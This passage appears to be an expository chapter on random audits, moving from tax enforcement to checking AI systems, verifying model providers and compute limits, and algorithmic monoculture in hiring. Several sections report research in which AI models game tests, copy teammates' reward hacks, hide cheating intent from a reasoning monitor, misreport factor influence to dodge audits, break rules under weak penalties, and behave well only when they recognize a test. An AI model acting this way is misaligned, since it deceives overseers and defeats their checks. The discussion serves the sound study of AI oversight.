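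estimated total = sum of yᵢ / πᵢ over all audited returns,

where yᵢ is 1 if return i is false and 0 if it is not, and πᵢ is its audit probability. Each false return in the risky group counts as 2.5 and each one in the other group as 90. The estimate is 1,050 false returns, or 10.5 percent, and over 40 percent of them are ones that the model did not mark. The method works only if every return has some chance of an audit and the authority knows what that chance is.

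If the authority had used all 500 audits on risky returns, it would have expected to find 300 false ones instead of 245, but it would not have known that there were about 450 more among the rest. Even with the random audits, that number is uncertain, because five false returns in a sample of 100 are consistent with anything from about 150 to 1,000 in the whole group. With 400 random audits and the same 5 percent rate, the range would narrow to about 280 to 690.

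A random share of this size is useful for measurement but probably too small to deter anyone. A taxpayer who knows the model will not flag their return faces a 1-in-90 chance of an audit, so cheating pays unless getting caught would cost at least 90 times the gain. The authority would need many more random audits or much larger penalties to deter people who have learned to avoid being flagged.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) measures evasion through its National Research Program, which audits a random sample of returns. The program samples some groups more heavily and weights the results to represent all taxpayers. The IRS uses these results to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time, and to update the formulas that select returns for ordinary audits.

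Random selection does not correct for what auditors miss. In the villages Olken studied, the official auditors mostly reported faulty paperwork, while the engineers' samples showed how much material had gone missing. Tax auditors can miss cash income or foreign accounts, so the IRS raises its estimates to include income its auditors probably did not find. That adjustment depends on assumptions that a larger sample would not test.

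Random audits can also show whether a selection system treats groups differently for good reason. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from taxpayers' names and where they lived. Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-income workers.

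Elzayn and colleagues used results from the random audits to test whether differences in evasion could explain this. They simulated other ways of selecting returns from people who claimed the credit. Choosing the returns with the most underpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Their audit rate tended to rise when the selection rule was designed to avoid audits that find nothing, or to detect wrongly claimed credits instead of all underpaid tax.

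These aims can lead to different returns being audited. Suppose one return has a 90 percent chance of a $500 error and another has a 50 percent chance of a $10,000 error. A rule designed to avoid fruitless audits picks the first, although auditing the second would recover $5,000 on average instead of $450. Such rules would be hard to compare using only records of ordinary audits, because those records contain too few of the returns that the existing system rates as safe.

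## Random checks on the work of AI systems

A company can estimate an AI system's error rate by checking a random sample of its decisions, just as a tax authority uses random audits to estimate how common evasion is. This works well for frequent mistakes but poorly for a harmful act that happens once and that nobody can undo.

### How much a clean sample proves

By the repeated-tries formula, if a share f of cases contain a fault, n random checks find at least one with probability

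1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Suppose an insurer lets a model settle claims, and one decision in 100 is wrong. A reviewer who checks 100 random decisions has a 63 percent chance of finding a mistake, and one who checks 299 has a 95 percent chance. So if 299 checks find nothing wrong, the insurer can be 95 percent sure that the model errs less than 1 percent of the time. If one check finds a mistake, the insurer needs 473 checks in total to support the same conclusion.

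Ruling out an error rate of f takes roughly 3/f random checks that find no errors, or about 3,000 for a rate of one in 1,000. This number hardly depends on how many decisions the model makes, so 299 such checks give nearly the same assurance for ten million claims as for 100,000.

Now suppose an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, takes 10,000 actions and a reviewer checks a random 500.

| Harmful acts among the 10,000 | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
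|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

Under the deterrence inequality, a 5 percent audit probability deters a single harmful act only if the loss from being caught is at least 20 times the gain from the act. Even a large penalty cannot restore a hospital's records after an AI system has wiped them, so actions like that need a check every time, before they take effect.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every fault. A reviewer who notices only half of them needs 598 clean checks instead of 299. A second model may do worse as a reviewer because it can share the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges overrate weaker models, especially those from the same provider.

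### Checking riskier cases more often

A company can also check riskier cases more often, as the tax authority did with risky returns. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used this method, called *stratified sampling*, to count how often AI coding agents cheated. A program flagged suspicious code, and language models read everything it flagged and a random 10 percent of the rest. In the first experiment, 22 percent of the flags were false alarms.

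Suppose a similar program flags 200 of an agent's 10,000 actions and has an 80 percent chance of flagging a harmful one. Reviewing all 200, plus a random 980 of the others, gives an 82 percent chance of catching a single harmful act. Choosing all 1,180 actions at random would give a 12 percent chance. But if the program cannot recognize that kind of harmful act, only the random checks in the first method can catch it, and the chance falls to 10 percent.

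Reviewers can also use past failures to decide what to check. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant, under a regulation that covered large orders and favored certified suppliers. When the regulation was worded as a plain statement of fact and enforcement was weak, an employee who mentioned an urgent deadline could bring every model's compliance down to 9 percent or less. Okamoto and colleagues recommend sending rushed requests to human reviewers and, since no model always complied, monitoring every transaction. Monitoring every transaction is practical here because a program can check whether a supplier is certified, which leaves human reviewers free to sample decisions that need judgment.

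Small groups of people may need extra checks too. If only 30 of the insurer's 299 checks involve customers who speak a minority language, 30 clean results cannot rule out an error rate of 9 percent on those customers' claims. The insurer can check more of these claims and then weight the results, as the tax authority did, to estimate the overall error rate.

Risk-based checks can backfire if the AI system's own reports determine what gets checked. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that must report how much each part of an input influenced their answer. In one example, a model predicts which of two job candidates an employer will hire, then reports how much race, lateness and experience mattered. A verifier can change one factor and see whether the answer changes, but has the resources to test only some factors.

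If a verifier tests only the factors that a model rates as most important, the model can avoid being tested by claiming that nothing mattered. This gives it a reason to lie, because each test uses only a few changes and even an honest report loses some points by chance. In a simulation, an agent that maximized its score falsely reported no influence for 37 percent of factors. When the verifier instead reserved 10 percent of its tests for factors chosen regardless of the report, about 98 percent of the agent's reports were truthful.

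The right share depends on how noisy the tests are. Suppose every factor changes the answer half the time and each test makes three changes. An honest report loses 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.083 points per test on average, while a report of zero loses 0.333. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, an honest report does better than a report of all zeros only if the reserved share is above 0.083/0.333, or 25 percent. With ten changes per test, the threshold falls to about 9 percent.

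### Checking which model a provider runs

Many companies pay an outside provider to run a language model. The provider could save money by running a cheaper version, and mistakes can also make the model's output worse. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which some providers of the model Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61 to 72 percent of the time on a rough measure of how the model used software tools. It also cites a bug that made Anthropic's models worse for weeks before anyone found it.

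A customer cannot check a provider's work just by rerunning a request and comparing the answers, because rounding differences can change the text even when the provider is honest. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues describe, 1,000 identical requests to a model produced 80 different answers, although the model was set to always choose the most likely token. In their method, the provider and the checker use the same random seed, so the checker can use a trusted copy of the model to predict almost every token. With an honest provider, more than 98 percent of tokens match. For each token that doesn't match, the checker measures how far it fell short of the predicted one, then averages the results.

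This method almost perfectly identified a model whose numbers had been rounded to four bits, using only 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs. Subtler rounding took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because a slightly altered model often matches the original on more than 95 percent of tokens. For one model, the basic score could not reliably distinguish a small change in temperature from normal differences between graphics chips.

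A small number of tokens is enough because a cheaper model affects every answer. If the provider used it for only one request in 1,000, 300 random checks would have a 26 percent chance of including one of those requests, but the provider would also save almost nothing. Random checks therefore work better against a provider trying to cut costs than against one trying to plant a single hidden flaw.

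Karvonen and colleagues' method needs a trusted copy of the model, which customers can get only if its developer has released it. For secret models, *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the provider publish a cryptographic *hash* of the model, a short fingerprint that would reveal any later change, and commit to a record of how it computed each answer. An auditor then sends random requests that look like an ordinary customer's, because a provider that recognized the auditor could use the promised model for those requests alone.

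*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) extends spot checks to *fine-tuning*, in which a provider trains an existing model further on a customer's data. The provider divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps of training, and records hashes at the block boundaries. The customer picks some blocks and recomputes them on secure hardware. If the provider has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten at random has a 65 percent chance of finding at least one altered block.

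The paper's estimates for an 8-billion-parameter model show how much the result depends on the kind of cheating.

| What the provider does | Blocks the customer checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the training steps | 5% of all blocks | 99.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the data with harmful examples | 20% of all blocks | 35.9% |
| Replaces 10% of the data with harmful examples | 10% of the blocks where data enters | 97.8% |
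| Alters 10% of the model's parameters in one step | 50% of all blocks | 50.0% |

Inspecting data where it enters catches far more poisoned data with fewer checks. The last row again shows the problem of the single harmful act. All the tampering fits in one block, so the chance of finding it is no higher than the share of blocks the customer checks.

The provider must also commit to its records before it learns which blocks the customer will check. In *SciCheck* (2026), a scientist who trains a model posts a hash of each stage's records to a public ledger. A random number generated afterward, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, then determines the sample. Checking during training is riskier, because the provider may notice a pattern in the early checks and tamper where later checks seem less likely.

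### Inspecting chips to enforce limits on training

Governments may one day want to limit the training of very powerful models and verify that other countries obey the limit. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed verifying compliance by inspecting a random sample of AI chips. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a hash of the part of the model in its memory. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would test whether those records could have produced the saved hash. The saves would need to happen at random times, since a developer who knew the schedule could swap in a harmless model just before each one.

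Random inspections can catch a single forbidden training run because a large run occupies many chips for months, and an inspector needs to find evidence on only one of them. Suppose a company owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and secretly uses 314 of them for a year, which is enough for about 10²⁵ calculations beyond the legal limit. Only work beyond the limit counts here, because earlier hashes would not prove a violation. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a 95 percent chance of having saved one in the past 30 days. Each inspection of a random chip then has about a 0.3 percent chance of finding evidence, and 771 inspections over the year have a 90 percent chance of catching the run.

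If the same 314 chips were hidden among ten million, inspectors would have to make about 77,000 inspections a year. Catching a run 13 times as large would take only about 6,000. Shavit also considered ten million chips that were each three times as fast as an H100, so a forbidden run would need fewer of them. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ calculations would then take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector made 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2021.

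Companies could lower the odds of detection by each contributing a few chips to a shared run, so inspectors would have to treat all the chips in a country, or in the world, as one pool. Inspectors would also need a complete list of chips, because unlisted chips would never be sampled. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory, which is feasible because only a few companies make the most advanced ones.

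In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate the search for hidden data centers from checks on the work that operators declare. They describe six sources of evidence: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Inspectors could also strip a random sample of chips layer by layer under a microscope to look for secret backdoors. This destroys the chips, so they could not do it to all of them. Baker and colleagues think countries could probably get around the technical measures until further research makes those measures more secure.

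Some newer proposals would monitor everything instead of taking a sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would record a hash of all data entering and leaving a data center, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work matches that record. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the current chips draw can reveal undeclared work, but the test could not fully separate one hidden run from declared work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that the IAEA increasingly supplements its inspections with round-the-clock surveillance. Constant monitoring makes sense if a single violation could be irreversible. As Shavit points out, people can copy a finished model without leaving a trace, so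 catching a violation a month after the training run ends may be too late.

### Choosing the checker at random

Checking a random sample of cases does little good if the person being checked can choose a friendly checker. Computer science conferences have had this problem with *collusion rings*, groups of researchers who arrange to review and praise each other's papers. Conference software usually matches papers to reviewers by expertise and stated interest, so a colluder can try to get assigned a friend's paper by claiming a strong interest in it.

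*Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) reports that some conferences now partly randomize which reviewers get which papers, and cites a 2020 method by Jecmen and colleagues. Randomizing limits a malicious reviewer's chance of getting the target paper, however that reviewer tries to game the system. With a limit of 20 percent per reviewer, a ring of three could still have up to a 60 percent chance that at least one of them gets the paper. A lower limit gives more protection but sends more papers to reviewers who know less about the subject.

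A company that reviews an AI system's decisions could also assign its reviewers at random, so that the team that built the system can't send doubtful cases to the most lenient reviewer. Random assignment would also make it easier to compare reviewers. If one overturns 2 percent of 500 randomly assigned decisions and another overturns 6 percent of a different 500, chance differences between their cases are unlikely to explain the gap.

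### Whether penalties deter an AI system

The threat of fines or lost customers can deter a company that runs an AI system, much as fines deter taxpayers. It is less clear that penalties can deter the system itself. The inequality p × L ≥ G applies to someone who knows the audit probability and wants to avoid the loss. A language model pays no fines, so a penalty can affect it only through what it reads while working or through training.

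Okamoto and colleagues tested how reading about penalties affects a model's compliance with a purchasing rule. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for an order, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions required a certified supplier and mentioned no penalty, Google's Gemini 3 Flash always chose one. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, its compliance fell to 34 percent. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, compliance returned to 100 percent.

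Gemini's choices under the two penalties fit the inequality. Obeying cost an extra $2,400, so a $2,400 fine could not make breaking the rule more expensive unless an audit was certain. But the inequality doesn't explain why a weak penalty was worse than none. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to Gneezy and Rustichini's experiment, in which late pickups increased after daycare centers began fining parents for them, because parents treated the fine as a price. For models that react this way, Okamoto and colleagues advise leaving penalty figures out of the instructions.

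The models differed widely. Five of the twelve still obeyed every time under the small fine. When the rule was worded as a plain statement of fact, with the same weak enforcement, news that another company had been fined raised compliance from 8 to 92 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12 to 80 percent for Gemini. These differences are large, but small ones mean little because each figure comes from at most 25 trials.

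Models also seem to need the incentives spelled out. When Zhang and colleagues showed five models the expected score for each possible report, the models nearly always picked the report with the highest score, whether or not it was honest. When the models had to work out the scores from a description of the audit policy, they responded much less to the incentives. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a model acting as an online merchant was told to exploit a reputation system that forgave a few complaints. It misjudged how often it could lie and lied so much that it lost its reputation. An audit rate set exactly at the deterrence threshold may therefore have little effect on a model that has never read it or that calculates badly.

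Vaid's experiments show another limit on deterrence when agents can see each other's work. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told them to report the problem if they could not finish the task. Four percent of agents cheated when the shared record showed only honest work, compared with 94 percent when it showed a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

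Agents often cheated even after seeing that an earlier cheat had been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. In another, copying fell only from 96 to 68 percent when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a teammate's cheat and penalized the teammate. One likely reason is that the agents could still see code in the record that passed the test. In the experiments with automatic grading, honest code also counted as rejected because it failed the faulty test, so an agent had little to lose by cheating.

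Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating more when they came before the system accepted a cheat. When the record showed one cheater and had no acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes research on whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading. Most of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In 84 trials where the record showed an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time, so the choice of model may matter more than the threat of an audit.

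Penalties during training can change a model directly, but they may teach it to hide a fault instead of avoiding it. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained the model extensively on it, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning.

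A model may also behave well only when it recognizes a test. Okamoto and colleagues set their experiment in an ordinary workplace chat to reduce this risk, citing 2024 work by Greenblatt and colleagues. Suppose a model makes a harmful choice in 2 percent of real cases but never in the 80 percent of tests it recognizes. It fails only 0.4 percent of tests, and 300 tests have a 30 percent chance of revealing no harmful choices. If the model could not recognize tests, that chance would be 0.2 percent.

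Reviewers can avoid this problem by sampling real work the model has already finished, so that nothing about a case shows in advance whether anyone will check it. The disadvantage is that any harm has already happened by the time they look.

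## How shared models make many decision-makers reject the same people

Employers that use similar models to screen job applicants can end up rejecting the same people. Suppose 100 people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer interviews the 25 it ranks highest. If all ten use the same ranking, the same 25 people get every interview and the other 75 get none. If the rankings are independent, each applicant has a 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6 percent, chance of being rejected by all ten, so on average only five or six people get no interview.

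These percentages are *systemic exclusion rates*, the share of people rejected by every decision-maker they face. The employers hold 250 interviews in both cases. Under a shared ranking, 25 people get ten interviews each, while under independent rankings about 94 people get at least one.

A high rate can occur even when no employer makes a mistake. If ten employers wanted the same qualities and judged them perfectly, they would all interview the same 25 people, and the rate would again be 75 percent. The harm comes from correlated errors, because when one employer wrongly rejects a strong applicant, the other nine probably will too.

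### How a more accurate ranking can lead to worse hires

Correlated errors can also hurt the employers. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own private ranking or buy a more accurate one from a vendor, which sells the same ranking to both.

Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. A private ranking puts them in the right order with probability 0.8 and in exactly the reverse order otherwise. The vendor's ranking is right with probability 0.88. If both firms buy it, they hire the candidates worth 10 and 2 when it is right, and those worth 0 and 2 when it is reversed. The expected total is

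0.88 × 12 + 0.12 × 2 = 10.80.

If both firms use private rankings, their mistakes are independent.

| Private rankings | Chance | Candidates hired | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 10 and 2 | 12 |
| One right, one reversed | 32% | 10 and 0 | 10 |
| Both reversed | 4% | 0 and 2 | 2 |

The expected total is now 10.96. With private rankings, the best candidate goes unhired 4 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent under the shared ranking, because the second firm can correct the first one's mistake.

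Yet each firm would choose the vendor's ranking. The table shows a firm's expected value, averaged over going first and going second.

| | Rival uses the shared ranking | Rival uses a private ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 5.40 | 6.01 |
| Firm uses a private ranking | 5.21 | 5.48 |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore buy it and get 5.40 each, although they would have had 5.48 each if neither had bought it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower. The firms' combined total is highest, at 11.22, when only one buys the vendor's ranking, because that firm gains accuracy and the two firms' mistakes stay independent.

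The paradox occurs only when the shared ranking is somewhat more accurate than the private ones, which in this example means between about 85.7 and 89.6 percent accurate. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the vendor would rather keep its own ranking. Above it, the extra accuracy makes up for the lost independence, and the firms hire better people by sharing the ranking.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a range always exists under two conditions. One is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. In the example, the first choice is then worth 5 on average and the second 2. The other condition is that the firm hiring second does better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking. Both conditions hold in several standard models of ranking errors, but not in all. In one model, sharing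 a ranking makes no difference, and in a simulation of another with 15 candidates, the second firm did better by using the same ranking as the first.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one with three candidates and normally distributed errors, sharing a model lowers the total by about 4 percent. In another with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551.

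### A limit on the loss

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show that if each firm picks the ranking that serves it best, given what the others do, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible choice of rankings would produce. This holds for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. (This is Robert Kleinberg, while the earlier paper is by Jon Kleinberg.)

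Their proof compares the firms' actual choices with the best arrangement. Some of the people a firm would hire in the best arrangement may already have been hired by an earlier firm. If those people account for at least half of the best total, the actual total is at least half as well. Otherwise, most of the value lies in people who are still available when the firm's turn comes. Each firm could then switch to the ranking it would use in the best arrangement and, on average, hire someone at least as good. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

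The bound assumes that no hire has negative value and, roughly, that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If rankings can violate the second assumption by any amount, as a severely biased ranking might, the loss can be arbitrarily large. The all-or-nothing rankings in the example above also violate it, although 10.80 is still 96 percent of the best possible 11.22. A guarantee of one half rules out a collapse in hiring quality but still allows a loss of 40 percent.

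### Large job markets

The advantage of independent judgment can grow with the number of employers. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many applicants, fewer jobs than applicants, and firms that all want the same qualities. Each firm sees a score for each applicant, which is the applicant's true value plus a random error. An applicant's error is the same at every firm under monoculture and independent across firms under polyculture. Every firm makes offers to applicants who score above a cutoff, applicants accept the offer they like best, and the cutoff is set so that the firms exactly fill their jobs.

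An applicant under polyculture needs only one score above the cutoff, so their highest score decides whether they get a job. Selecting people this way works well when everyone gets many scores. Suppose two applicants have true values of 0.6 and 0.4, and the error in each score is equally likely to fall anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. If each gets a single score, the weaker applicant scores higher 32 percent of the time. If each gets 25 independent scores, the weaker applicant has the higher best score only about once in 600 times. With that many scores, both applicants have almost certainly had an error close to 0.5, so their best scores differ mainly because their true values do.

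Peng and Garg prove that when firms evaluate applicants independently (polyculture), they together hire almost exactly the best applicants as the number of firms grows, even though each firm judges badly and they exchange no information. When all firms use the same algorithm (monoculture), they make the same share of mistakes however many firms there are. With enough firms, independent evaluations therefore lead to better hires than a shared algorithm, even if the algorithm is much more accurate than any one of them.

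This depends on extreme errors being rare. Hedden and Raghavan point to *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024), which finds the opposite when such errors are common enough. The highest of many scores then mostly reflects the largest error, so as the number of firms grows, every applicant's chance of a job becomes the same, regardless of ability.

Applicants may have reasons to prefer monoculture. In Peng and Garg's model, anyone who gets an offer under monoculture gets one from every firm and can take their favorite job. Under polyculture, a strong applicant is more likely to find work but less likely to get their first choice. Someone with savings might therefore prefer monoculture for the chance of a better job, while someone who badly needs a job would prefer polyculture.

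### Rejections across employers in real hiring

Real screening falls somewhere between the identical and independent errors that the models assume. Bommasani and colleagues' pymetrics records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. Over half a million people applied more than once. Of those who applied to four positions, pymetrics recommended 10 percent for none of them. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8 percent, all four would have rejected about 3 percent. For people with ten applications, the 4 percent rate mentioned earlier exceeds chance by an even larger factor.

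Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that served more than one employer, but few people applied to two employers that used the same model. A more common cause of repeated rejections was probably that different models used the same game results. Twelve of the games were common to every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone for most of a year.

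To find out whether applying more widely would help, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants. Among the 939 people with usable results, even the least successful passed 52 models. Because nobody applies to 495 jobs, the researchers also simulated applications to jobs that shared some applicants with the ones each person had actually chosen. It took 25 applications to bring the share of people rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, whereas ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

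For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed a 2022 study in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. Some of those companies may have used screening software, but probably not all from the same vendor. The share of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce, and chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.69).

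This contrast is weaker evidence against shared vendors than it appears. Kline and colleagues designed their fictional applicants to be equally appealing, so none was a poor candidate everywhere. Real applicants differ in ability, and some would be rejected by ten employers even if each judged them well and independently. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the pymetrics applicants were, so they cannot tell how many of the extra rejections were mistakes.

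Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says in an interview (Smith 2026, *Q&A*) that the study contains no causal evidence. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants past the first screen and see how they do. This would help supply the missing information about mistaken rejections.

### How similar language models are

Employers that choose different language models may still get similar decisions. Kim and colleagues measured shared mistakes using multiple-choice questions with known answers. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for guessing.

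Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across companies. An employer that switches to a more accurate model to avoid its rivals' errors may therefore share more of them.

Kim and colleagues had 20 language models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. In their simulated market, 20 firms hiring for the same job each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model scored highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. The expected share would be 0.3 percent if the firms' rankings were independent and 75 percent if every firm used the same model. Some of the excluded applicants may have been poor matches for the job, so zero would not be the right target.

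They also simulated who ends up hired, using people's ratings of the résumés as the measure of quality. Among the markets that used language models, the one in which every firm used the same randomly chosen model hired the fewest highly rated applicants. The best results came from firms using the latest model from each of five companies. These models agreed with each other more than a random mix of models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

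*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examines how models come to agree. The study tested ten openly available models from different companies, each in two versions. The *base* version was trained only to predict text, while the *post-trained* version was trained further to follow instructions and give useful answers. Each model repeatedly chose which of two invented applicants to interview for a vacancy. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age.

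Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6 to 17.3 percent. If each model had independently been equally likely to favor either applicant, the rate would have been about 1 percent.

| Setting | Who counts as excluded | Observed rate | Rate with independent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
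| Pymetrics, four applications | People recommended for no position | 10% | 3% |
| Pymetrics, ten applications | People recommended for no position | 4% | 0.02% |
| 20 firms with randomly chosen language models | People outside the top quarter at every firm | About 20% | 0.3% |
| Ten post-trained language models | People whom at least nine models reject | 17.3% | 1% |

Much of the rise in the exclusion rate after post-training, from 5.6 to 17.3 percent, probably reflects better judgment. Skills, degrees and past job titles explained 16.5 percent of the variation in the post-trained models' choices, up from 9.3 percent in the base models. If ten perfect judges chose between the same two people, all ten would reject the weaker one and the exclusion rate would be 50 percent, so one would expect the rate to rise as models get better at the task.

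The differences between demographic groups are harder to defend, because the groups had the same qualifications. After post-training, exclusion rates ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across the eight combinations of race, gender and age. Age mattered most. The rate averaged 20.1 percent for applicants whose graduation dates implied they were 45 or older, and 14.5 percent for those who appeared to be 35 or younger. Post-training increased the bias against older applicants in eight of the ten models. When models share a bias against older applicants, using ten different models gives those applicants little protection.

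These experiments used short, structured profiles instead of full résumés, and models small enough to run on a single chip, so the exact rates may not carry over to the systems employers use.

### When the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan object that exclusion rates like these are a poor guide to who ends up without work. In the opening example, if each of the ten employers hires one person, ten of the 100 applicants get jobs whether the rankings are shared or independent. Under a shared ranking, the second-best applicant still gets a job, because once the first employer has hired the top applicant, the second-best is at the top of the next employer's list. They think passing a first screen is worth little to someone who never gets the job, although they accept that an interview can bring practice and encouragement.

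If every employer hires everyone above a fixed score, more people get hired under polyculture, where employers use different algorithms. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that in this case polyculture has more jobs to begin with. They see no evidence that using different algorithms would substantially lower unemployment.

This is a strong reply to the claim that monoculture puts more people out of work, but a weaker reply to claims about the other harms.

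The number of people who get interviews can vary, because one applicant can take up several interview slots. When all ten employers use the same screening model, 75 of the 100 applicants get no interview, so they have no chance to impress an interviewer and correct any mistake the model made. When the employers use independent models, an applicant whom nine models misjudge may still get an interview at the tenth employer. The number of jobs stays the same, but better applicants may get them.

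The fixed-number argument also holds only if employers go back to the people they rejected. If the ten employers each want to hire three people and all interview the same 25, they can fill at most 25 of their 30 jobs unless they then interview people further down the list. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that hiring searches can fail when firms pursue the same candidates.

Hedden and Raghavan think lending works roughly like hiring, because lenders have a limited amount to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. This comparison is less convincing for a lender that approves everyone whose risk is acceptable and can raise more money when demand grows. Such a lender has no quota, so a shared model can change how many people get credit.

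Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10 percent of good borrowers and wrongly approve 10 percent of bad ones. If they share a model, all three refuse the same 10 percent of good borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 percent of good borrowers are refused by all three, but 27 percent of bad borrowers can find a lender that approves them, up from 10 percent with a shared model. The lenders would probably raise their cutoffs in response, which would shut out some good borrowers again. Using different models can still reduce exclusion, but by less than the error rates alone suggest.

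Even when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared model changes which people are not hired. In Peng and Garg's analysis, monoculture, where firms share a model, excludes more of the strong applicants whom firms would have hired if they had judged correctly. Applying elsewhere doesn't help these applicants, because they get the same score.

Whether a shared model is more likely than separate models to shut out a whole social group depends on its flaws. Hedden and Raghavan consider a case in which every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, though not always the same group. A shared algorithm is then certain to exclude the group it ranks last, while separate algorithms might leave each group some jobs. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one cannot exclude a whole group this way, but a combination of separate decisions still could. They add that a single algorithm may be easier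 to check for discrimination, because outcomes depend directly on its ranking.

The pymetrics results suggest that such checks have to examine each position separately. American regulators use a *four-fifths rule*, under which a job's selection process needs scrutiny if it selects one group at less than 80 percent of the rate of the most successful group and the gap is statistically significant. When results were averaged over all positions, pymetrics passed for every racial group. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6 percent failed for Black applicants, and those positions received 26 percent of Black applicants' applications. Averaging hid these disparities, but the results do not show that sharing a vendor caused them.

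Monoculture may also leave the same people jobless year after year, but Hedden and Raghavan argue that polyculture can do this too. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B gets no job. If both rankings reverse the next year, B is still left out. Under a shared ranking, a reversal would move the last candidate to the top. Which system leaves people out for longer depends on how often the rankings change and how much they depend on traits that people cannot alter.

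### Whether a shared model invites gaming

When employers share a model, an applicant who learns how to inflate their score at one can do the same at the others. They can also learn how from friends who applied to any of those employers.

Hedden and Raghavan point out that polyculture can encourage gaming too, because most applicants need only one job. In the earlier example, a month of drilling added 10 points on one of five tests, and a month of study added 3 points on all five. If five employers each use a different test, an applicant who is 8 points short on all of them would still fail every test after studying, but would get a job by drilling for one. An applicant who is only 3 points short would do better to study, which would bring five offers instead of one. Under polyculture, the incentive to game is therefore strongest for people who are far from qualifying honestly.

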